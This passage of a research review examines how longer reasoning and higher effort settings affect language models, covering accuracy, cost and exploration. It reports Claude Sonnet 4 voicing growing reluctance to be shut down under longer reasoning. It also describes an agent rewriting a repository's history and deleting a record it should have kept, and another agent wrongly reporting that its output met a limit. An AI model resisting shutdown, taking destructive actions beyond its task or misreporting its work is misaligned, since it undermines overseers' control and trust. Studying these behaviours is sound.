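Sampling noise can't explain Sonnet 4's 13-point drop. Survival Instinct has 953 questions, so the standard error of each share is about 1.6 points even if we count the three responses to each question as one. A drop that large would be unlikely to occur by chance even once among the 135 combinations of nine models and fifteen question sets.

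This result is unusual, though. Gema and colleagues focused on Survival Instinct because it showed the clearest trends, and even there only Sonnet 4's score fell consistently as it reasoned for longer. Most of the other results were flat or noisy. o3-mini got worse with longer reasoning on questions about short-term reward. On questions about accepting changes to their goals, several models scored lower with reasoning on, but further reasoning made little difference. Gema and colleagues say that clear effects like this depend on the model and the task. Their broader warning, that models that seem aligned without extended reasoning may become progressively more misaligned with it, is based mainly on Sonnet 4's results.

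### How the wording changed

Gema and colleagues describe Sonnet 4's answers without reasoning as simple denials, such as "I don't have a sense of self-preservation or fear of discontinuation". With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote about reluctance and concern at no longer being able to interact with people and help them.

The published examples show a smaller contrast. One question asks whether it would matter to the model if its developers turned it off. With reasoning disabled and an instruction not to think, Sonnet 4 still wrote several sentences of deliberation before answering. It expressed uncertainty about its own experience and chose the answer that accepted being turned off, because that seemed to claim less. With the largest reasoning budget, it expressed just as much uncertainty but wrote that introspection suggested "something like a preference" for continuing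 to exist. It then chose the other answer because it considered that more honest.

On the question about the better assistant, the change happens within a single trace. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Sonnet 4 mentioned that it might prefer to continue, decided that users getting better help mattered more, and accepted being unplugged. With 16,384 tokens, it first reached the same answer by the same argument. It then wrote that the question was really about its subjective experience, reported "a subtle reluctance about potential termination", and changed its answer.

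This resembles the fruit question, where Opus 4 reached 2 and then abandoned that answer as it kept reasoning. But 2 was the right answer there, and nobody knows the right answer to how Sonnet 4 feels about being unplugged. In the second half of the longer trace, Sonnet 4 also moved from what would be best for users to how it felt, a somewhat different question that is closer to the wording of the prompt.

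### What the score leaves out

The score records only the letter the model chooses and discards the rest of what it wrote. Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its preference was real or only a "simulated response", and Gema and colleagues say that this distinguishes its answers from more worrying forms of self-preservation. A model that explains at length that it is almost evenly split between the two answers gets the same score as one that objects firmly, if both choose the same letter.

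The instructions may also have contributed. A question about feelings requires little calculation, so a model that must use a budget of thousands of tokens can do so most easily by continuing to examine the feelings. The researchers report no results for the safety questions from the cautioned setup, in which using the whole budget was optional. The condition without reasoning used an entirely different prompt, so the wording may explain some of the difference between no reasoning and a little reasoning.

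The study measured only what Sonnet 4 said about being turned off. It did not test whether the model would act on its stated preference if it could.

### Three explanations

Longer reasoning may reveal a disposition that the model already has. On this view, the model's short answers repeat a denial it learned in training, and it stops repeating that denial when it reasons for longer. Gema and colleagues lean toward this interpretation when they write that more compute "may surface models' subjective preferences".

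Alternatively, the reasoning may produce the stated preference. A model that writes several paragraphs of first-person introspection has to continue that text plausibly, and people who write about their own death usually express some reluctance. The objection would then come from continuing the text rather than from a stable preference.

Longer reasoning may also just make answers more random, but that could explain at most ten of the thirteen points by which Sonnet 4's share fell. Random choices between two options average 50%, so its share would fall from 60% to 55% if half of its answers became random, and to 50% if all of them did. Randomness can't explain o3's change at all, because o3's share moved away from 50%.

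Several experiments would help to separate these explanations:

- Researchers could ask each question many times at each budget. A settled preference should give the same answer to the same question nearly every time, but erratic reasoning should give both.
- They could use prefix probing on the long traces to find the sentence after which the model changes sides. If removing that sentence and letting the model continue usually restores the earlier answer, the text is producing the preference. If the model keeps arriving at the objection by other routes, a prior disposition becomes more likely.
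- They could put the same question about a fictional assistant. If long reasoning makes the model attribute reluctance to any character, the result says little about Sonnet 4 itself.
- They could give the model a task in which it can avoid being shut down, and vary the reasoning budget. A disposition ought to affect what the model does as well as what it writes.

### Thirty answers to the same question

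A later study with several of the same researchers asked each question many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They collected at least 30 answers per question and split the error into two parts. Bias is the part that comes from the model's average answer being wrong, and variance is the part that comes from its answers differing from one another. Their main measure is the share of error due to variance:

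$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \left(\text{bias}_i^2 + \text{variance}_i\right)}$$

The sums run over the questions in a set. Error-incoherence can differ between models that give the same share of safe answers. Suppose two models answer each of ten questions about shutdown thirty times. One objects every time on five of the questions and never on the other five, while the other objects half the time on every question. Both accept shutdown in 50% of their answers, so they get the same score on Gema and colleagues' measure. But in the version of error-incoherence that measures errors by squared distance, the consistent model scores 0 and the erratic one 50%.

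Hägele and colleagues tested Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on GPQA, general knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs and the Perez safety questions. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. Survival Instinct showed this pattern too, although results on the safety sets varied and some were noisy. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every sample. The researchers picked this question as one of the most variable in the data, so it doesn't show typical behavior.

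They also removed the answer options and let the models reply freely, which addresses part of the objection to forced choices. An embedding model turned each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the researchers measured how far the thirty replies to each question spread around their average. The spread was generally larger on questions with longer reasoning. But differences in wording also increase the spread, even when replies take the same position, and the measure doesn't show whether the replies became more or less accepting of shutdown.

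Sorting questions by average reasoning length compares different questions, and those that are hardest to settle would probably get varied answers at any length. Hägele and colleagues therefore split the answers to each question at the median length. On GPQA, the longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but much more incoherent, and they found the same on software repairs when they split by the number of actions.

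The researchers did not report this split for the safety questions, where it would be relevant to Sonnet 4's stated preferences. Such a split would also need careful interpretation, because a trace that reaches one answer and then reverses is longer for that reason alone. When the researchers requested more reasoning on GPQA, accuracy rose, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The abstract's claim that failures become more incoherent the longer models reason therefore holds when reasoning length varies naturally, but not in general when a user requests longer reasoning. The inverse-scaling study found the same difference between its two setups.

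### Objections to the "hot mess"

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the median split in a different way. It argues that a short chain of reasoning can plausibly justify only a few answers to a question, while a long one can justify more. Longer traces would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whatever the model. The post disputes only what the correlation implies about models. The objection fits the shutdown questions well, since Sonnet 4's longest trace on the better assistant set out a case for each option before choosing.

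RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, mainly criticizes the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent can't pursue a goal effectively. In the paper, the word refers only to the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so a model that almost never fails can be highly incoherent, and one that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. With error measured by squared distance, a model that objects to shutdown in one answer out of thirty has an error-incoherence of 97% on that question, and one that objects in 29 out of thirty has 3%. Error-incoherence can therefore rise as objections become rarer.

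RobertM also disputes the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were less incoherent on easy MMLU questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, but Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They found a clearer increase in incoherence with size in small networks trained to imitate an optimization procedure, which differ greatly from deployed models. RobertM concludes that in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size, and he rejects any extrapolation to superintelligent systems. He accepts that the researchers could have honestly reported a result about task length.

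One of the researchers conceded part of the criticism in a reply under RobertM's post. They agreed that the term had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise, and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment. The abstract in the conference listing of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that models become more incoherent as they reason for longer, while the revised abstract limits this claim to their failures.

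Another commenter defended the substance, arguing that it is much better for a model's errors to be mostly variance, because an unintended goal would then not persist from one run to the next. This is a reasonable point about long-term plans, which need consistent effort, but it is less reassuring about shutdown, where a single refusal might be enough to cause harm. Hägele and colleagues showed that averaging many answers from o4-mini removes most of the variance, but they note that this is impractical for a model acting in the world, since it usually can't undo its actions.

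## Effort settings in the models of 2026

Gema and colleagues requested longer reasoning with token budgets, keywords and instructions in capitals. Newer models have a simpler control, the effort setting, with levels that usually run from low through medium and high to "xhigh" (extra high) or "max". Some models also have a "none" level, which turns reasoning off. The user picks a level before knowing how hard the task will be.

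### What the setting changes

As Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the software sends the effort level along with the request, and the model has learned in training how thorough to be at each level. The model's weights are the same at every level. When the model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many calls, effort also affects how many files it reads, how much it checks, and how far it gets before it comes back to the user. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, Claude still reasons about a hard enough problem, but less than at high effort.

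*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways developers build effort levels. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in its instructions, while Alibaba's Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. DeepSeek-V4 learned from specialist models trained under different length penalties. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 with a penalty for attempts that exceed a token budget for the problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained its open-weight model Inkling with a numerical effort value and a penalty for every token. "High" on one model is therefore barely comparable to "high" on another.

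Inkling's design is the closest to the value of computation, because effort can act as a penalty on each token. In the earlier example, one more check gained 0.25 − 0.26*p* in accuracy for an answer with probability *p* of being right. If the token penalty for a check rises from the two points assumed there to five, checking stops being worthwhile when *p* is above 77%, rather than 88%. At half a point, the limit is 94%. A model that responded correctly to the penalty would therefore write about the same amount at every effort level on an easy question, where its first answer is almost certainly right, and use the extra effort only where that answer is less certain.

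### What developers advise for simple tasks

OpenAI suggests using no reasoning for tasks where speed is critical and reasoning brings no benefit, such as voice, fast information retrieval and classification. Some of its newest models no longer offer that option. It recommends low effort for work such as data analysis, drafting and customer support, and xhigh only if users' own tests show a clear benefit. Anthropic recommends low effort for simpler tasks that need speed and low cost. Most Claude models default to high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium.

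Both companies warn against choosing the highest effort setting by habit. Anthropic writes that Claude Fable 5.2 gets most of the gain from extra effort by the high setting, and that gains beyond it are uneven. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Effort* warned that max can lead to "overthinking" by Opus 4.7 on some less demanding tasks. In long agent prompts, by contrast, Haiku 5.5 is more likely at low effort to skip searches or checks, or to stop early.

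The companies also claim that the models adapt by themselves. OpenAI writes that its models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every effort level. Hallie, who works at Anthropic, writes that higher effort generally won't increase Claude's usage on simple tasks, and that the company watches for overthinking during training. Researchers can test these claims by running the same model on the same task at every level.

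### Eight models at every level

Sun and colleagues tested eight models at several effort levels: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the open-weight models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. At each level, every model attempted the 30 problems of AIME 2026 ten times and the 198 questions of GPQA four times. The models also attempted two sets of agent tasks once per level: the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. Max was too expensive to test on the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so the highest level for those models was xhigh.

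More effort helped on the exams. Between the lowest reasoning level and the highest, Kimi K3 went from 65.7% to 90.7% on AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 went from 72.3% to 97.3% on AIME, and Inkling went from 65.3% to 87.9% on GPQA. The seven models with a low setting gained an average of 12.8 points on AIME from low to high, but only 1.1 from high to the top level, partly because several models were already above 90% at high.

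Results on the agent tasks were less orderly. The table shows the share of Terminal-Bench tasks that six of the models solved. The last column is xhigh effort for the GPT-5.6 models and max effort for the others.

| Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
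| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | not offered | 77.5% | not tested | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | not tested | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

Luna's gain is much larger than the noise, and the other two GPT-5.6 models improved up to high. Inkling did best with reasoning off. With 89 tasks and one run each, the 95% interval around each figure is roughly ±10 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

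Some scoring rules also penalize high effort. Terminal-Bench tasks have a time limit, which a model that reasons for longer is more likely to hit. On SWE-Bench Pro, a repair that passes the tests but costs more than $5 counts as a failure. These rules make sense for comparing products, but a drop in accuracy under them does not necessarily mean that the extra reasoning led the model to wrong answers.

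Results on forecasting are similar. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and had agents forecast 330 events, such as election winners, updating their predictions as articles arrived. GPT-5.5 was run at five effort levels. Its accuracy, meaning how often the outcome it rated most likely was the right one, improved up to high effort but no further at xhigh. The model also made many more tool calls at high effort. These are a likely source of the gain, because the agent could use them to find new information, which a model working alone on a mathematics problem cannot do. When new articles stopped arriving, GPT-5.5's final accuracy at xhigh was 17.9% instead of 24.8%. With 330 questions, the standard error of each accuracy figure is about 2.4 points, so a small gain from xhigh could have gone unnoticed.

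Sun and colleagues cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large evaluation of agents in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

### Tasks lost at a higher level

Sun and colleagues mainly argue that total scores hide losses on individual tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to xhigh effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73 of 89. All eight models lost at least one task between their lowest and highest effort levels. The extra reasoning may not have caused these losses.

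Chance alone would produce much the same result. Suppose a model solves each of 89 tasks with probability 0.9 at both levels, so that effort makes no difference at all. The expected number of tasks that it solves in the first run and fails in the second is

$$89 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 8$$

The expected number gained is also eight. The real figure for a model with a 90% average would be lower, because a model solves some tasks nearly every time and others never, and its results on those tasks rarely change between runs. But running the same model twice at the same setting should still produce a handful of reversals in each direction.

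If high and xhigh were equally good, each of Sol's 13 reversals would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. A split at least as uneven as the observed eight to five would then occur 58% of the time. Sol's results therefore give no reason to think that xhigh was better or worse than high.

Sun and colleagues recognize the problem and call the reversals "observed" rather than established. They also looked for reversals in DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks for which other researchers had published four runs of each task at each level. They counted a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower level and failed all four times at the higher one. Each of the five models available lost tasks between every pair of adjacent levels. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 from high to xhigh. By the coin-toss test, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 36%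 of the time.

Luck still affects the results under this stricter rule, but mostly on harder tasks. A model that solves a task 90% of the time will almost never fail it four times in a row. If it solves the task 30% of the time, it has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts at one setting and a 24% chance of failing all four at another. The task therefore counts as lost 18% of the time without any change in ability. Luck could also explain the exam results, where Inkling failed all four attempts at medium on five GPQA questions that it had solved at low. A model that guesses among four options would show this pattern on 22% of questions, so about 23 guessed questions would be enough to explain all five.

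According to a footnote in the paper, the reversals in the repeated runs occur "at rates comparable to chance". This is the most important sentence in the paper for anyone who wants to know whether more effort harms performance on particular tasks. The abstract gives a different impression by stating that higher effort "frequently fails on tasks that lower effort solved". That is true, but lower effort also frequently fails on tasks that higher effort solved.

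The researchers reply that the reversals matter whatever causes them, because a user gets a single run and not an average. But luck affects a single run at low effort just as much. If the losses are random, a user who chose high effort and failed has no reason to regret the choice, except that it cost more.

Individual cases of higher effort harming a task may still be real, and the fruit-counting questions show that such harm is possible. But researchers would need about 60 runs at each effort level to show with reasonable confidence that the success rate on one task had dropped from 90% to 70%.

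### The price of effort on tasks already solved

The findings about cost are much stronger. For each model and benchmark, Sun and colleagues compared spending on the tasks that the model solved at every effort level, where extra effort could not have improved the result. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. On Terminal-Bench, moving from low to xhigh multiplied the cost by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24.

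Much of this money pays for reading input rather than for reasoning. An agent rereads the whole history of its work at each call, so if every call adds the same amount of text, the total reading grows with the square of the number of calls. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's calls per task nearly doubled between low and xhigh, from 14.7 to 28.4, while its charges for input text rose about 3.5 times, from $0.17 to $0.60. On DeepSWE, reading accounted for 69% to 91% of the bill and reasoning for at most 15%.

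This also explains why turning reasoning off can raise the total cost. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every level, it made 21.5 calls on average with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, apparently because a model that doesn't plan works by trial and error. Turning reasoning off saved the reasoning tokens, but the charges for input text were twelve times as high as at low effort, and the total cost was 4.6 times as high.

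These results are evidence against the claim that higher effort generally doesn't increase token use on simple tasks. If the effort level only changed how the model weighs extra tokens against a better answer, token use on easy tasks should barely change with the level. Sun and colleagues conclude that effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on token use. The developers could still be right in the weaker claim that, at the same level, their models use fewer tokens on simple tasks than on hard ones. Some of the extra tokens also guard against errors, as repeated checks in mathematics do, since the model could not know that every level would solve these tasks.

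Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning that the buyer can't tell how much of it was needed even after seeing the result. A car owner whose brakes work after an expensive repair doesn't know whether a cheaper one would have worked. Similarly, a user whose task succeeds at xhigh doesn't know whether it would have succeeded at a lower setting, and can't inspect the raw reasoning because OpenAI and Anthropic hide it.

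Sun and colleagues also count the user's waiting time, which they value at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. At that rate, waiting makes up 58% to 98% of the total cost of the agent tasks that a model solved at every effort level. This assumes that the user sits idle while the agent runs, which is often untrue, but for someone who has to wait, the delay matters more than the bill.

### More checking, right or wrong

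To see how agents use the extra effort, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 label the steps in the agents' runs on 30 Terminal-Bench tasks and 30 software repairs. The largest change between the lowest and highest reasoning levels was in evaluation, which includes planning a test, running it and confirming the result. On the software repairs, all eight models checked more at the highest level, whether they solved a task at both levels or failed it at both. Higher effort also made agents more likely to look for an existing solution instead of working one out, so the researchers repeated the software tests in an environment that blocked this.

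On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's checks per task rose with higher effort from 6.6 to 12.3 on tasks it solved at both effort levels, and from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. Most of the added checking went to tasks it already solved at low effort. This resembles what Chen and colleagues found in QwQ and R1, which rechecked easy problems more often than hard ones. The Terminal-Bench figures are based on labels that Claude Sonnet 5 gave to its own runs, so they depend on how well it recognizes its own checking.

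More checking doesn't help if the model checks the wrong thing. In a DNA sequence design task, Sol at its highest effort reported that its output met a numerical limit, but the output failed the benchmark's test of that limit. The low-effort run passed. In another task, which was to clean up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at max effort but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep. These may be chance failures like the others, but they show how a model can carefully verify its work against its own misreading of the task.

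### Starting low and escalating

If nobody can predict which tasks need more effort, one option is to let the model choose the effort level. Sun and colleagues gave each model the task description and told it to choose the lowest level that would still solve the task. The models' choices did not consistently beat random ones.

The other solution is to wait for a failure. The model first tries the task at its lowest reasoning level, an external test checks the result, and only if the test fails does the model start again at its highest level. The researchers call this "naïve laddering". Let *s* be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and let $C_L$ and $C_H$ be the costs of a low-effort and a high-effort attempt. The expected cost is

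$$C_L + (1-s)\,C_H$$

This is less than $C_H$ whenever $C_L/C_H$ is smaller than *s*. If low effort costs 40% as much as the highest level, it has to succeed more than 40% of the time to save money. GPT-5.6 Sol meets this condition easily on Terminal-Bench. The formula predicts a saving of about 37%, but the actual saving was 17%, probably because the tasks that need a second attempt are harder and more expensive than average.

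Laddering cut the median cost by 25% on AIME, 42% on GPQA and 16% on the corrected software repairs, compared with always using the highest level. On Terminal-Bench, Sol's success rate rose from 83.0% to 88.6% and Kimi K3's from 73.0% to 84.3%, both at lower cost. But costs rose for four of the eight models. DeepSeek V4 Flash's rose by 88%, which is possible only if its low-effort runs cost nearly as much as its max-effort runs.

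The paper stresses that laddering matched or beat the highest effort level for every model on every benchmark. This result was guaranteed, because the researchers reconstructed the policy from existing runs instead of running it, and they counted a task as solved if either the low-effort or the high-effort attempt had solved it. A fairer comparison, which they made with the repeated runs on DeepSWE, gives every policy a second attempt after a failure. The table shows the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

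| Model | Low, then low | Low, then highest | Highest, then highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7%, $4.78 | 57.5%, $5.50 | 61.5%, $6.14 |

Here "highest" means xhigh, except for GLM-5.2, whose two levels are high and max. Two attempts at the highest level solved the most tasks for all five models, which is further evidence that more effort helps on hard tasks. Laddering lowered Sol's score by 3 points and its cost by 37%. It is a poor choice for Luna, because low effort almost never succeeds on these tasks and a second attempt at xhigh adds 13.5 points for 12 cents.

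All of these results depend on a reliable test. The experiments used the benchmark's own grader, which is correct by definition. A programmer with a good test suite may come close to that, but someone who wants a legal summary or a forecast has nothing similar. If the test passes a wrong result, the model doesn't get a second attempt. On Terminal-Bench, the retry succeeded on roughly 12% of Sol's tasks after the first attempt had failed, and laddering beat always using xhigh by 5.6 points, so a test that missed about half of the failures would eliminate the advantage. The model's own checks are a doubtful substitute, since in the DNA task they approved a result that the grader rejected.

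## What the failures show about the learned search procedure

Reasoning models recheck answers they already have, abandon lines of reasoning that could still succeed, and sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Several different search procedures could produce these failures. Three accounts of what models learn from outcome training each fit part of the evidence, and they predict different results when the training or the task changes.

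### Three accounts of the same failures

On the free-token account, the model searches well by the standard of its training objective. The reward counted only the final answer, so below the length cap an extra check might help and was not penalized. Checks that look wasteful to a user who pays by the token were therefore sensible in training. If this account is right, longer traces should not reduce accuracy, and the waste should mostly disappear once training penalizes length.

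On the miscalibration account, the model searches reasonably given the probabilities it implicitly assigns to its current answer being right and its current line of reasoning working out, but those probabilities are wrong. It may underestimate a correct answer and check it again, or underestimate a good line of reasoning and abandon it halfway. If this account is right, the model should check and switch more often when its confidence is lower. Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy, because a model that underestimates its correct answers will sometimes replace them.

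According to the habit account, training made certain phrases more likely in certain kinds of text, such as "wait" after a result or "alternatively" after a few lines of algebra, and these phrases steer the text that follows. The model keeps little track of what it has established, so the phrases appear whether or not there is a reason to check or switch approaches. If so, surface features of the question should predict when the model checks or switches, and a model should be able to learn this behavior by imitating a few traces.

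| | Free tokens | Miscalibration | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can longer reasoning lower accuracy? | Only on tasks unlike those in training | Yes, when the model doubts right answers | Yes, when the wording triggers the wrong routine |
| What predicts a check or a switch? | Nothing in particular | The model's confidence | The wording of the question and of the recent text |
| What does a charge for tokens do? | Removes waste and keeps accuracy | Cuts useful and useless checks alike | Makes the usual phrases rarer |

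### What the earlier findings favor

Chen et al. and Wei et al. both used training that favors shorter answers to cut the number of tokens substantially with little change in accuracy. This fits the free-token account. But later checks so rarely alter an answer that removing them at random would also do little harm, so these results don't separate the accounts well.

The free-token account explains why wasteful checking survives training, but it does less to explain the form the checking takes. As Zhang and colleagues point out, free tokens can leave a model indifferent between correcting an error and avoiding it. That indifference doesn't explain why models check easy answers more often than hard ones, as Kang and colleagues found. The fruit-counting questions are a bigger problem for the claim that models learn to search well, because Claude Opus 4 became less accurate on them when researchers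 requested more reasoning. A good search procedure would have kept the earlier answer. It is fair to reply that nothing in training resembled those questions, but that reply limits the claim to questions like the ones in training.

The best evidence for miscalibration is the experiment in which Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a wrong answer into a model and got longer traces on that question. Changing what the model would have guessed changed how much it checked. But there is also evidence that a model's internal activations carry a signal of whether its answer is correct, and that the model doesn't use this signal reliably. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) supports this view. It reports that when the search over possible reasoning chains was widened, the models found short chains, assigned them high confidence and stopped, though the effect levelled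 off as the search grew wider. If the information is already in the model and ordinary sampling uses it poorly, the problem is in how the model acts on its beliefs, which the strict miscalibration account doesn't address.

The habit account explains imitation most easily. Fine-tuning on 50 of R1's responses was enough to make a conventional model write longer answers. When trivial questions were worded like the birthday paradox, models applied the solution to the famous problem. In biochemical experiments, how strongly models said they would explore was unrelated to how novel their experiments were.

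Li and colleagues found that features of the solution's state, such as whether the model had already verified its current result, helped to separate steps with a failure from comparable steps without one. This suggests that the failures are not purely a habit of phrasing, which should not depend on the state of the solution. Their finding that half of the steps with a switching word abandoned a dead branch is harder to interpret, because a model that switched at random would do the same if half of the open branches were dead at any given moment.

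### Direct tests with feedback

Researchers have also tested exploration directly, in tasks where the model acts, receives a result and acts again. These tasks provide outside feedback, which a mathematics trace lacks.

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a slot-machine problem described in words. The main version had five buttons. One paid 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt, GPT-4 made 500 choices per run, and in more than 60% of the runs it pressed the best button only a handful of times and then never again. A rule that always presses the button with the best average so far has the same weakness. If the best button pays nothing on its first press and any other button pays on its first, the rule never returns to the best button, which happens 35% of the time at these payout rates.

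Only one of their configurations explored well. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason before choosing, and a summary, computed outside the model, of the number of presses and the average payout for each button. The same prompt without the summary failed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that the models can explore if given the right prompt, and the other is that they will fail wherever nobody can write such a summary. All three models are long out of date.

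Later bandit studies report more mixed results. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) found that models exploit well on small problems but get worse on moderately sized ones. Reasoning models beat non-reasoning models of the same size from the same provider. Language models were also good at picking a few promising actions from a very large set described in text, and a conventional algorithm could then test those actions.

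*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that models stick to one of two options when they should still be sampling both, and that raising the randomness of their output mostly changes how this behavior looks. I would put less weight than the paper does on the result from one of its two tasks, because both options in that task give a reward 25% of the time, so sticking to either does not lower the expected reward.

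*Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of bad priors. The experiments changed only the text labels on the actions. Models explored less when the labels suggested which action was good, which improved results when the suggestion was true and severely damaged them when it was false. Models also explored substantially more after negative rewards than after equivalent positive ones, although adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which action is best. Austin and colleagues attribute both effects to associations learned from ordinary text. A model that starts with a strong guess and then under-weights the evidence against it is searching with bad priors, and Dang and colleagues describe a similar early guess in traces.

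### An open-ended game

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used the game Little Alchemy 2, in which a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines elements to make new ones. There are 720 elements, and only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations (1.3%) produce anything. The average number of elements found in 500 tries was as follows:

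| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Humans | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

Pan and colleagues then asked how much uncertainty and "empowerment" guided each player's choices. Uncertainty favors elements the player has seldom used, while empowerment favors elements that open up many further combinations. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to one, so a player who understands the words should prefer "human". The conventional models relied mostly on uncertainty and gave empowerment almost no weight, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, reduced repeated combinations, but most of the new combinations failed.

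This is the strongest single piece of evidence that the learned search is capable, but it comes from one reasoning model in one game. The game's recipes are easy to find online, so o1 may have recalled some of them, though GPT-4o presumably had similar training data and found a fifth as many elements. The title's explanation, that conventional models choose in early layers before later layers compute empowerment, is based on correlations inside the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Switching off the feature linked to uncertainty made most of Llama's moves invalid, so the causal explanation is hard to check.

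### Hidden peaks and false trails

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei et al., 2026) tests models on three tasks that contain traps. In the hill task, the model queries points on a hidden curve with seven low peaks and one high, narrow one. In the tree task, some branches give high rewards at first and then stop improving, while others start with low rewards that rise later. In the clause task, the model sets 15 true-or-false variables and learns how many of 120 hidden conditions it has met. One condition on four variables counts 80 times, and a random setting has a one-in-sixteen chance of meeting it.

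The score is the best result found, as a share of the maximum. For comparison, the researchers wrote simple rules of a few lines each. The rule for the hill task spreads 80% of its queries across the whole range and uses the rest near the best point so far. The table gives scores for 48 queries, made either in one thread or in four separate threads of twelve:

| Model | Hill, 1 thread | Hill, 4 threads | Tree, 1 thread | Tree, 4 threads | Clauses, 1 thread | Clauses, 4 threads |
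|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 nano, medium | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Simple rule | 0.97 | | 0.96 | | 0.84 | |

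In a single thread, every model in the table did worse than the simple rule on every task. In the failed runs the researchers examined, a small conventional model queried around a low peak, followed one branch to its end, or changed only a few variables at a time. More reasoning did not reliably help. Medium reasoning raised the score in three of nine comparisons and lowered it in six, counting those for Qwen3-8B, which the researchers also ran both ways.

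The gain from separate threads is the most informative result. An ideal searcher could make the same 48 queries in one thread as in four threads of twelve, so it would gain nothing from splitting. JafariRaviz and colleagues explain the gain by a success probability that grows more and more slowly with the budget. For example, if the probability is proportional to the square root of the budget and is 20% for the full budget, it is 14% for half the budget, and at least one of two independent halves succeeds 26% of the time. If the probability were 90% for the full budget, two halves would succeed only 87% of the time. Splitting therefore helps a searcher that usually gets stuck and needs to start afresh.

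The rules had an advantage because the people who designed the traps also chose the rules' settings. The main results come from one instance of each task, though tests on 50 instances showed the same trends. A more serious limitation for this report is that GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and Qwen3-8B could reason for at most 2,048 tokens, so the study is weaker evidence about long reasoning than about the underlying models.

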